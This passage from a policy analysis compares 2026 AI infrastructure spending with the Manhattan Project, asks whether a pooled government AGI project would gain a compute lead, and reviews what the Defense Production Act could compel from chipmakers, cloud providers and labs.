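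Wachter and Wachter project US GDP of about $31.5 trillion for 2026, 0.4 percent of which is $126 billion. The companies' February forecast of $650 billion was 5.2 times that amount, and $730 billion is 5.8 times. The GDP projection may be a little low. It assumes growth of 3 percent before adjusting for inflation, but GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent after inflation in the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). If GDP turned out a trillion dollars higher, the ratio would fall only from 5.8 to 5.6.

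Comparing costs in today's money gives a much larger ratio. The whole Manhattan Project cost $22 billion in 2008 dollars, and prices have risen by roughly half since then, so it would cost about $33 billion now. The February forecast was about 20 times that amount, and the October forecast about 22 times.

That calculation compares one year of company spending with five years of the project. It is fairer to compare single years. The Army spent about 43 percent of the project's total in 1944, or about $14 billion in today's money. The companies' $730 billion is about 52 times as much.

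Federal outlays are now a little over $7 trillion a year, so the Manhattan Project's 1.0 percent share would be roughly $70 billion. The companies are spending about ten times that.

| Measure | Manhattan Project | Equivalent today | Companies in 2025 ($359 billion) | February forecast for 2026 ($650 billion) | October forecast for 2026 ($730 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cost, adjusted for inflation | $2.2 billion | $33 billion | 11 times | 20 times | 22 times |
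| Peak-year cost, adjusted for inflation | $0.94 billion | $14 billion | 26 times | 46 times | 52 times |
| Peak-year share of GDP | 0.4% | $126 billion | 3 times | 5 times | 6 times |
| Peak-year share of federal outlays | 1.0% | $70 billion | 5 times | 9 times | 10 times |

Both numbers compare 1944 with 2026, but one is 52 times and the other 6 times because the American economy now produces about nine times as much as it did in 1944, after inflation. A dollar of the same purchasing power was therefore a much larger share of the economy in 1944.

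### Which measure to use

The Manhattan Project's cost after inflation is the right measure of whether the country could afford another one, and it easily could. Meta alone spent $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, slightly more than the whole project would cost today, and the four companies together spend that much about every two weeks. But this comparison exaggerates how much larger today's effort is, because the country is so much richer now.

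Share of GDP is the best guide to effort because it accounts for economic growth as well as inflation. By that measure, spending on the AI build-out is about six times that of the Manhattan Project, subject to the problems with the company totals described below.

A program's share of federal outlays helps show how much priority the government gives it. The measure is an odd fit for private spending, which doesn't come from the federal budget, but it gives a sense of what the government would have to spend to compete. Matching the four companies in 2026 would require a sum equal to about a tenth of current federal spending.

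The annual budget of a "Manhattan-scale" AGI project also depends on the measure used. It would be about $126 billion at the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, but only about $70 billion at its share of federal outlays, because the government spent about 40 percent of GDP in 1944 and spends a little over a fifth now. Even the larger budget is less than Meta, the smallest spender of the four, expects to invest in 2026.

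If the government spent the same share of GDP on AI today as it did on the bomb, it would not be even the fourth-largest investor. This is a serious problem for the premise that a state project would have more resources than anyone else. Supporters can reply that the government could spend a larger share this time or use data centers that companies have already built. They can add that a state project could concentrate its money on one goal, while the companies have customers to serve. These replies are reasonable, but supporters who make them are proposing something different from repeating the Manhattan Project at its original scale.

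The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s is in some ways a closer comparison. Private investors paid for it because they expected to make money, as they do now. Wachter and Wachter estimate that telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP. The five companies they cover spent 1.2 percent of GDP on AI infrastructure in 2025, and they forecast 2.4 percent for 2026. The Manhattan Project is useful for judging the scale of AI spending, but it's a poor guide to how long private investors will keep paying.

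### What the company totals include and leave out

Only part of this money goes to AI. Amazon's capital expenditure includes warehouses and delivery equipment, and all four companies were building data centers for ordinary computing long before the AI boom. In the third quarter of 2026, by Fitzgerald's figures, Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capital expenditure, or about 65 percent. Even that share includes storage and other services that have little to do with AI.

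Subtracting what the companies invested before the boom gives a rough estimate of their AI spending. The four invested a total of $150 billion in 2022, according to Wachter and Wachter's figures. If their ordinary business still requires about that much, the AI part of the 2026 total is about $580 billion, which is 1.8 percent of GDP, or 4.6 times the Manhattan Project's share. The true figure could be higher, because some of the 2022 spending was already for AI, or lower, because the companies' other needs have probably grown since then.

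The totals also cover spending worldwide. A data center that Microsoft builds in Europe counts toward its capital expenditure but uses no American land, electricity or construction labor. The companies don't publish a simple breakdown by country. In part of its work on data center investment, Epoch AI assumes that about 70 percent is in the United States, which it considers roughly in line with where hyperscalers spend. Applying that share to the $580 billion gives about $405 billion, or 1.3 percent of GDP, and lowers the ratio to about three.

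Other problems make the company totals too low. The totals leave out smaller companies that own AI data centers, such as CoreWeave and Elon Musk's xAI. Wachter and Wachter estimate that five of these companies spent about $38 billion in 2025. When a hyperscaler rents computing power from one of them, it records the payments as an operating expense, so the data center never appears in the hyperscaler's capital expenditure.

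Some large projects are missing for a similar reason. Meta owns 20 percent of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost a total of $41 billion. Outside partners are paying for most of the construction, so most of the cost won't count as Meta's investment, even though Meta will lease the finished buildings starting in 2028 and 2029.

Capital expenditure also excludes wages, electricity and other running costs, while the Manhattan Project's total includes its payroll and the cost of operating its plants. A full comparison would therefore add AI researchers' salaries and the cost of running data centers to the companies' spending. This would raise the ratio, though some of those running costs go toward serving customers, which the Manhattan Project did not have.

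Higher prices account for some of the recent growth. According to Apricitas, computer prices were rising in early 2026 at close to their fastest pace on record, and memory prices had more than tripled in a year. Adjusting for general inflation doesn't correct for this, because most other prices rose much more slowly.

### Imports and the data center share of GDP

Dividing company spending by GDP overstates data centers' share of GDP. GDP measures what people produce inside the country, and most of the computers come from abroad. If a company spends $100 million on a data center, including $65 million for servers from Taiwan, only the other $35 million adds to American output. Axios explains that statisticians subtract imports for this reason.

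Apricitas reports that in late 2025 the US was importing computers and their parts at a rate of nearly $400 billion a year, mostly from Taiwan, Mexico and Malaysia. The economy was then growing at an annual rate of 4.4 percent. After subtracting the imports, Apricitas found that AI investment contributed only about 0.3 percentage points of that growth.

Alphabet's accounts can be used to estimate roughly how much imports could change the comparison. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65 percent of its investment in technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, and about 35 percent to data centers. If all the equipment were imported, all the construction were American, and the other companies divided their spending the same way, about $142 billion of the $405 billion of AI investment in the United States would be American production. That is 0.45 percent of GDP, almost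 the same as the Manhattan Project's share.

This estimate is low because Nvidia designs many of the chips in the United States and keeps much of what buyers pay for them, and American factories make some of the other equipment. But it does show how much of the physical work happens abroad. The Manhattan Project had to find its construction crews and build its factories at home during a war, whereas the hyperscalers can buy from Taiwanese factories with money they earn or raise around the world. Imports don't make the build-out any cheaper for the companies, so they still belong in a measure of company spending. They matter instead for measuring how much of America's own labor and industry AI has taken over.

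One can estimate data center investment from national statistics instead of company totals, but the result depends heavily on what one counts. Apricitas adds together all US investment in data center buildings, computers and software and gets more than $1 trillion a year, or about 3.5 percent of GDP. Software makes up around three-quarters of that, and much of it has nothing to do with AI, so 3.5 percent is too high to compare with the Manhattan Project's share of GDP.

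Epoch AI uses a narrower definition with three parts:

- **Buildings.** It takes spending on data center construction from the Census Bureau.
- **Computers.** It works out how computer investment would have grown if the trend from 2015 to 2022 had continued, and attributes everything above that to AI.
- **Networking equipment.** It makes its own estimate from company revenues and market research, because the official category also includes ordinary telecommunications equipment.

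Epoch AI's method avoids two of the main problems with company totals, since it covers only the United States and tries to leave out ordinary computing. But it could overestimate AI spending, because some of the above-trend growth in spending on computers may come from businesses that have nothing to do with AI. It could also underestimate AI spending if companies have cut their other computer purchases to pay for AI.

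Apricitas's figures for late 2025 allow a rough version of this calculation. Data center construction was running at about $42 billion a year. Investment in computers was about $270 billion, roughly $117 billion more than in late 2022. Epoch AI's figures for Ethernet switches, the main kind of data center networking equipment, imply about another $25 billion in the United States. Adding construction, the increase in computer investment, and switches gives about $185 billion, or 0.6 percent of GDP.

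That is about half the 1.2 percent that comes from dividing the four companies' 2025 spending by GDP. Most of the gap disappears after the same corrections as before. Subtracting $150 billion for ordinary business from $359 billion, and taking 70 percent of the remainder for the United States, leaves $146 billion. The national figure should be somewhat higher, because it covers every company in the country and reflects the pace at the end of a year in which spending rose quickly. Both methods therefore put American AI data center investment in 2025 at around half a percent of GDP, slightly more than the Manhattan Project at its peak.

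Both estimates may be somewhat low because, according to Apricitas, official statistics have trouble counting computer parts. The four companies' spending has also roughly doubled since those estimates, so data center investment in the United States is probably now well above 1 percent of GDP.

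## Whether pooled money and computing power would buy a lead

To build the best AI model, a government would need more resources than the largest single developer, but it could spend far less than the whole industry. The four hyperscalers' $730 billion is therefore the wrong figure to compare with a state project's budget. Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five labs with the most compute together used less than half.

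The labs also use much of their compute for inference, which means running finished models for users. Only the compute left for experiments, training and other research counts in a race to AGI.

### What the largest labs spend on research

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. The company reportedly spent $16 billion on all compute in 2025. Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimates that about half of that compute went to research. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026. If the split is still even, about $25 billion of that will go to research.

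Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, projects that OpenAI will spend $14.1 billion on inference in 2026, which would leave $36 billion for research. Inference will probably cost more than that, leaving closer to $25 billion for research. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that OpenAI's revenue grew by about 50 percent between the second and third quarters, and more paying customers usually need more inference.

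OpenAI's accounts also give a rough upper limit. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. OpenAI therefore spent about $21 billion that quarter, or $84 billion at an annual rate, on everything from chips to salaries, except for some costs that the adjusted figure leaves out.

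Anthropic disclosed more about its finances in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. It spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, and less than a third of that went to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts its compute spending in the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion. If the split stayed the same, Anthropic is now spending about $26 billion a year on research compute.

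Google doesn't publish a budget for Google DeepMind, so it can only be estimated from DeepMind's chips. Epoch AI counts chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as Nvidia's H100 counts as two. Its median estimate for the end of 2025 is 1.58 million for DeepMind and 1.74 million for OpenAI. If DeepMind's spending per chip, growth and research share were all like OpenAI's, it would have about $23 billion for research in 2026. Both the chip count and the similarity to OpenAI are guesses. Epoch AI's range for DeepMind's chips is 1.0 to 2.5 million, which would put DeepMind's research budget between $14 billion and $37 billion.

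| Lab | All compute, 2025 | All compute, 2026 | Research part, 2026 | $125 billion as a multiple of the research part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $16 billion | $50 billion | $25–36 billion | 3.5 to 5 |
| Anthropic | $7 billion | $40 billion (third-quarter rate) | about $26 billion | about 5 |
| Google DeepMind | not published | not published | $14–37 billion (rough estimate) | 3 to 9 |

The Manhattan Project's share of GDP would be about $125 billion a year today, roughly three to five times what any one lab spends on research compute. The premise about resources looks much more plausible when the comparison is with a single lab than with the whole industry.

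The project's spending advantage may not last long. In You's analysis, Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At those rates, each company's research budget would reach $125 billion around the end of 2027, roughly when a project that Congress funded next year would be getting started. Anthropic's filing also describes about $800 billion in chip contracts, enough to pay for more than six years of the project. Epoch AI doubts that the labs' spending can keep growing this fast for more than a few years unless AI speeds up the whole economy, but the labs would need only a few years to match the project's budget.

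Google could respond even sooner. Alphabet's capital expenditure is about $200 billion this year. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's AI compute, so Google could roughly double DeepMind's compute without buying more chips, although its cloud customers and advertising business would suffer.

### Epoch AI's estimate of a pooled training run

In July 2025, Berg and Ho (2025) of Epoch AI made the most detailed attempt to work out what a state project could do with its compute, in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*. They asked how large a training run the US government could complete by the end of 2027 if it started a project that pooled the private sector's compute and spent as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. They assumed that money and political support would be plentiful.

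They gave the project $244 billion a year for three years. That is 0.8 percent of GDP, the share that went to all of NASA in the 1960s and twice the share of the Manhattan Project. Their calculation, from a note to the article, is a single line of multiplication:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2×10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar × (100 × 24 × 3,600 seconds) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2×10²⁹ FLOP

| Factor | Meaning |
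|---|---|
| 0.8 | Share of the budget that buys hardware |
| 1 + 1.3 + 1.3² | Three years of purchases, with a dollar buying 30 percent more computing power each year |
| $244 billion | Budget for each year |
| 2.2×10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar | Operations per second that a dollar bought in 2025, using the H100's price |
| 100 × 24 × 3,600 | Seconds in a 100-day training run |
| 0.4 | Share of the chips' top speed that training achieves in practice |
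| 2 | Speedup from doing arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones |

The first four factors give the computer's top speed, about 1.7×10²² operations per second, equivalent to 17 million H100s. The last three turn that speed into the total number of operations in the run.

Berg and Ho describe the result, 1.2×10²⁹ FLOP, as about 10,000 times the compute that went into GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. But they put GPT-4 at 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP, which makes the ratio only about 5,700. The 10,000 fits the 2×10²⁹ FLOP they give at the start of the article, which seems to be a compromise between this method and a second one.

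The size of the training run scales with the budget, so at the Manhattan Project's share of GDP the run would be half as large, about 6×10²⁸ FLOP, or 2,800 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

The second method counts the chips that would exist anyway, regardless of the government's budget. Berg and Ho started with about $99 billion of AI hardware already in the United States, after depreciation. They added about $230 billion a year by extending the trend in Nvidia's sales and assuming that the American share of the world's AI compute would stay about the same. The total was 27 million H100-equivalents, which they say could do about 3×10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days.

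That total is higher than their assumptions support. An H100 can do about 9.9×10¹⁴ operations per second with 16-bit numbers. With the same 40 percent utilization and the same doubling for 8-bit arithmetic, 27 million of them would do about 1.8×10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. Reaching 3×10²⁹ would take 65 percent utilization or a run of more than five months. Even with this corrected, both methods give a run thousands of times larger than GPT-4's.

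The electricity estimate has a bigger problem. Berg and Ho calculated that the 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use of 5.7. They thought this was manageable even if all the chips were in one place, because companies planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired generation in 2027. But 7.4 gigawatts is only about 270 watts per H100-equivalent. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts for its 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or about 1,100 watts each.

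Chips are becoming more efficient, and at Berg and Ho's rate of 40 percent a year, two years of progress would cut OpenAI's figure roughly in half. The pooled run would then need about 15 gigawatts, which is still more than the planned gas plants could supply. The project would probably have to spread the run over several sites, which would make the power easier to find but the engineering harder.

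### What pooling adds and what money adds

Berg and Ho think a national project could put AI scaling about two years ahead of schedule, and they attribute about one of those years to consolidation alone. If one organization had all the compute and devoted the same fraction of it to its largest run as companies do now, that run would be four to five times larger. Training compute has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI, so the gain equals about a year of growth at that rate.

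Newer figures give a slightly smaller number. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, formerly xAI) add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is 3.5 times what OpenAI had, enough for a lead of about ten months. The project could extend that lead by also taking the chips that serve customers. If those are about half the total, it would have seven times OpenAI's research compute, enough for a lead of about 16 months. But this would take ChatGPT and Claude offline and cut off the revenue that pays for the chips.

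Berg and Ho point out that $244 billion a year was about what American companies were on course to spend on AI hardware anyway, so new government money doesn't explain the other year in their estimate. Most of that year must come from putting a much larger share of the pooled chips into one enormous run, whereas a company would divide them among many experiments and products.

Adding money to private spending would do little if it were spread across the industry. American AI investment is around $405 billion this year, by the rough estimate in the previous section, and another $125 billion would raise it by 31 percent. If the largest training run grew in proportion, it would reach that size about two months early.

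Giving all the money to one project would do more, although less than the table of lab budgets suggests. The labs mostly rent their chips, so $50 billion pays for a year's use of a very large fleet, while a project that bought its chips would pay several years' worth of rent up front. At the prices in Berg and Ho's formula, $125 billion, which matches the Manhattan Project's peak-year spending as a share of GDP, would buy about 3.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's compute to roughly quadruple during 2026, to about 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. Perhaps half of that would go to research, which is about as much compute as the government project would have.

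The project would own the chips and have about 15 million of them after three years. OpenAI would presumably also have more by then than it has now. So a lead in compute has to come mainly from pooling what the companies already have. Whether the government could make them hand it over depends on law and politics rather than the project's budget.

### How the estimate has aged

Berg and Ho listed several reasons to doubt their estimate. The most serious is that Congress might only agree to a national project during a war, perhaps over Taiwan, and the same war could cut off Nvidia's supply of chips. They also left out how the project's own demand would affect prices. That now looks like a bigger omission, because Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30 percent that year. Epoch thought Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely causes. A government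 buying on the same scale would push prices up further.

Berg and Ho also warned that money can't remove all the delays in a large training run, because a developer has to try a new method at small scale, then at medium scale, and then do trial runs to reduce the risk that the big run fails. They think this may be part of why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more work than expected. They were describing a jump to a run 500 times as large as the largest at the time, xAI's Grok 3, which used 4×10²⁶ FLOP.

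A pooled run would take a larger share of compute than final training runs normally do, based on Denain and Wu's figures. The final training runs of the models OpenAI released accounted for about 10 percent of its research compute spending in 2024. At two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12 and 23 percent. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, and unreleased models. A 100-day run on every chip in the project would use 27 percent of a year's compute, leaving less for testing whether the method works.

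Private spending has since passed the budget that Berg and Ho assumed, even on the previous section's narrower estimate of American AI investment. The chips have also arrived early. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, including about 4 million in the last quarter. Quarterly sales have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to its *Data Insights*. On that trend, the world total passed 27 million in the spring of 2026 and will be around 50 million by the end of the year. If half of those are in the United States, the country will then have nearly all the chips that Berg and Ho expected a national project to have at the end of 2027.

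Berg and Ho were right about the chips, but this weakens the case for a state project. Part of what a government would have bought is already in company data centers, and no company has chosen to put all of its chips into one training run. Companies may lack the money, be unwilling to cut off their customers, or have decided that such a run isn't the best way to get a better model.

### Whether the largest run wins

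Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, offered evidence for that last explanation on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that labs agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, and developers have long used it to track the gains from extra compute.

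Kaplan says algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for getting more capability from the same compute, has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is under a quarter of Grok 3's compute and less than a thousandth of the compute in Berg and Ho's pooled run.

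According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. Anthropic attributes such gains to reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Comparisons between the companies are loose because OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different text and the models were tested under different settings.

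The 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Reinforcement learning can improve a model at the same pretraining loss and uses more compute to do so, but because the figure already counts that compute, it doesn't support the idea that the biggest run wins. Vladimir Nesov makes a better objection in a reply. Kaplan wrote about "most" models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. The best model of the year may still have needed a very large run.

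A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is cheap by the labs' standards. Denain and Wu estimate a run's cost by dividing its FLOP by the useful speed of a chip and multiplying by the rental price. Their ranges for rental prices and pretraining utilization put the cost of 10²⁶ FLOP between $120 million and $560 million, or higher if reinforcement learning made up much of the run. Anthropic spends about $26 billion a year on research compute, so the final run for a typical Claude model costs at most a few percent of that.

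The companies' records also suggest that having the most computing power doesn't guarantee a lead. Anthropic's compute bill was just over 40 percent of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025. Yet by late 2025 and early 2026, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, nearly all insiders agreed that Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered. OpenAI has since recovered, and the newsletter calls the contest "too close to call". Google owned the most AI compute at the end of 2025, about three times as much as OpenAI used, and Meta also owned more than OpenAI used, but neither had a clear lead.

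These cases are a good warning for a state project, which would look more like Google than like Anthropic in 2025. But they cover only differences in compute of about two or three to one, and Google never gave DeepMind all its resources. A project with seven or ten times the research compute of any rival would be outside the range of these cases.

### Compute as a research resource

Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with the first half of Kaplan's argument, because better algorithms come largely from experiments, and experiments need chips. The full argument therefore suggests that a state project should pool data centers and use them for many experiments, rather than only hire researchers. It wouldn't need one huge training run.

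Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model to show how the two inputs combine. Researchers come up with ideas and compute tests them, so either one is of limited use without the other. In the version Tadepalli borrows from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

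A project with 4.5 times the leading lab's compute and the same amount of research labor would improve its algorithms about twice as fast, since 4.5^0.45 is about 2. If it also had 4.5 times the labor, its algorithms would improve 4.5 times as fast. That second estimate is too optimistic for a consolidated project, because researchers at competing labs often work on the same problems and would get in each other's way if they all joined one team.

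The exponents are guesses, though Tadepalli says the main result doesn't depend on them. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had estimated that AI caused 80 percent of the past year's speedup in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that growth in the company's research compute caused much of the speedup, and that AI caused less than half. If so, a government could speed up research by giving the same researchers more chips.

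AI makes this effect stronger. Labor in the model can be human or AI, and AI labor runs on chips. As AI agents do more of the research, compute comes closer to being the only input that matters. In 1942, spending more on uranium separation plants could not produce more physicists, but a data center can now run thousands of AI agents that do some of a researcher's work.

Some algorithmic improvements also depend on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that they barely help in small training runs but help a lot in large ones. In a made-up example, a method saves 10 percent of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Developers with more compute can find such methods first, and a rival that steals one gains little from it without chips of its own. This is probably the best argument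 for very large runs, though nobody outside the labs knows how much recent progress is of this kind.

Outsiders disagree about how much compute contributes to AI progress. Peter Gostev of the model-testing company Arena AI, quoted in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), thinks new breakthroughs probably come from using more compute. Kaplan has seen one lab's training runs from the inside, so Kaplan's account should carry more weight than an outsider's on how large those runs were. It is weaker evidence of what would happen to a lab that lost half of its chips for experiments.

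### How long the advantage would last

A lead is the time the next-best developer would need to match the best one's current capability. Extra compute gives a project a head start, but better algorithms let rivals reach the same capability with fewer chips. Estimates of how quickly that happens differ.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, found that the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. An earlier study, which covered only pretraining, from 2012 to 2023, found a factor of three each year.

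The table shows how many months a rival with constant compute would need to match the project's current model through better algorithms. Berg and Ho expect about a 4.5-fold advantage from consolidation alone. A 16-fold advantage corresponds to the full two years by which they think a national project could speed up scaling.

| Algorithms become more efficient each year by | Months to cancel a 4.5-fold advantage | Months to cancel a 16-fold advantage |
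|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 16 | 30 |
| 6 times | 10 | 19 |
| 16 times | 7 | 12 |
| 60 times | 4 | 8 |

MIRI's rates are probably right for a rival that can study the leader's products, because they measure how fast followers catch up. A follower can read the leader's papers, train on its model's answers, or just learn that something is possible. Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. A project that kept its models private would be harder to copy, so a rate closer to six times a year might apply.

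Comparing Z.ai with its larger rivals gives a rough check. Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute in the year to mid-2025, while OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024, or 23 times as much. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. If a 23-fold advantage in research compute gives a lead of about half a year, another 4.5-fold would add about three months. This is weak evidence, because the budgets and the test are from different years and the test covered only cyber capabilities. But it fits the lower end of the table better than the upper end.

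The value of pooling also depends on who the next-best developer would be. A project that absorbed OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind would have no American rival of similar size, so its lead would be over Chinese developers, who are already behind. Pooling would extend that lead by between a few months and a year. Aschenbrenner thinks that even a few months could decide a war once AI becomes superintelligent, and anyone who agrees would find the extra time well worth having. For almost any other purpose, it would be a modest gain for a step as large as taking over an industry.

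A head start could grow if the project's research went twice as fast, but that depends on keeping the researchers. In Tadepalli's model, a project with 4.5 times the leading lab's compute would still make faster progress with as little as 30 percent of that lab's research labor, so it could lose many researchers and stay ahead. But the model assumes that researchers are interchangeable, and Anthropic's success on a smaller budget suggests that they aren't. If the researchers who knew which experiments to run left, the project would mostly use its extra chips to test worse ideas.

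## What the US government could command and what it has done

To have more computing power than any lab, a government project would have to get most of it from companies. US law gives the president strong powers over orders for goods and services, but much weaker powers over people and companies.

### The Defense Production Act

The most important of these laws is the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), which Congress passed soon after the Korean War began. The original act let the president requisition property, ration consumer goods and fix wages and prices (Neenan and Nicastro, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, 2023). Congress let those powers lapse in 1953, but three other parts of the act remain.

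Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. Under Title III, the government can help companies expand production with loans, purchase commitments and equipment for private factories. Title VII lets competing companies make agreements with each other, at the government's request, without breaking antitrust law.

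The Defense Production Act covers anything that promotes "national defense", which Congress has expanded to include energy production, critical infrastructure and space. An AGI project would easily qualify. The Pentagon uses the act's power over orders to attach a priority rating to virtually every eligible contract. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, says the government used its allocation power under the act to ration metals during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the Covid pandemic, but hardly at all in between.

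Most of the act will expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it. The previous deadline was September 30, and the draft text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved it to December. President Trump signed the stopgap funding law in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A lapse might not matter for long, since Congress has renewed the act retroactively before. The act expired in October 1990, and Congress backdated its renewal ten months later to cover the gap.

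A House committee has voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the Defense Production Act for five years but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) says this could restrict the president's discretion. The limit probably wouldn't restrict an AGI project much, because presidents can declare national emergencies on their own.

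### What a DX rating would do

The government has two priority ratings, DO and DX. Suppliers must put DO orders ahead of ordinary commercial orders, and DX orders ahead of both. The Defense Logistics Agency says a DX rating needs the explicit approval of the secretary of defense, whom the administration calls the secretary of war. He could therefore give an AI program a DX rating without a new law.

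Suppose a state project ordered 100,000 chips from Nvidia with a DX rating, for delivery on March 1. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019), Nvidia would have ten working days to accept or reject the order. It couldn't reject the order on the grounds that it had already promised the chips to Microsoft, and it couldn't charge the government more than it charged for comparable orders. If Nvidia couldn't meet the date without delaying other customers, it would have to divert chips from their orders, even chips that were ready to ship.

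Nvidia would also have to put the DX rating on its own orders for parts, and its suppliers would have to do the same. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) gives the example of a company that receives a rated order for a navigation system and must use the same rating to buy semiconductors for it. But American regulations don't bind a factory in Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced chips. A DX rating could move the project ahead of Nvidia's other customers and could apply to TSMC's plants in Arizona, but it couldn't make TSMC's Taiwanese plants produce more for Nvidia.

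A DX rating would be more useful for gas turbines. GE Vernova builds large ones in South Carolina, and customers can wait years for delivery. The rating could move the project to the front of the line, but an electric utility would then wait longer because the number of turbines would stay the same. The government could use Title III to increase that number, but this takes much longer because someone has to expand a factory first.

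The most important use of rated orders may be to obtain computing power. Rated orders can cover services, and the labs mostly rent their chips. A project could place a DX order for cloud computing with Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and the cloud company would have to serve it ahead of OpenAI or Anthropic. The act protects suppliers from liability for complying, which should cover breaking a contract with a lab. On a plain reading of the act, the government could assemble much of a pooled computer this way without acting against the labs directly.

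Nobody has used a purchasing law to reassign an industry's main resource on such a scale, and a court might doubt that the law allows it. The government would also have to pay for the compute, which would require a very large appropriation: OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

A DX rating is only valuable while few others have it. The Department of Defense (2022) listed 16 DX programs, including Trident missiles, the B-2 bomber and the presidential aircraft. None was identifiably an AI program, though three were listed only by number. When two DX orders conflict, the supplier fills them by required delivery date. This is a problem for the USCC's broadly worded proposal, because if every AI company's orders had the rating, suppliers would fill them before those of hospitals and utilities, but no AI developer would gain an advantage over another. A state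 project trying to overtake the labs would need a rating that the labs didn't have.

### Researchers and models

Title I of the Defense Production Act excludes "contracts of employment", so the government can't use it to make an AI researcher take a job or stay in one. It could order Anthropic to perform a contract, but Anthropic's researchers could still resign. In the 1940s the Army could assign drafted soldiers with scientific training to Los Alamos. The government could do something similar today only if Congress brought back the draft.

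Models are a harder case. The government can clearly get priority access to a product that a lab already sells. Beyond that, Rozenshtein distinguishes two demands the Pentagon might have made of Anthropic in February 2026. It could have asked for Claude without the contract terms that ban certain uses, or asked Anthropic to retrain Claude so that the model itself no longer refused.

The argument over contract terms could go either way. The government would say that it was buying the same model on different terms, and Anthropic would say that an unrestricted Claude is a product it doesn't sell. Rozenshtein thinks the government is slightly favored by the act's broad allocation language, which covers services "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary.

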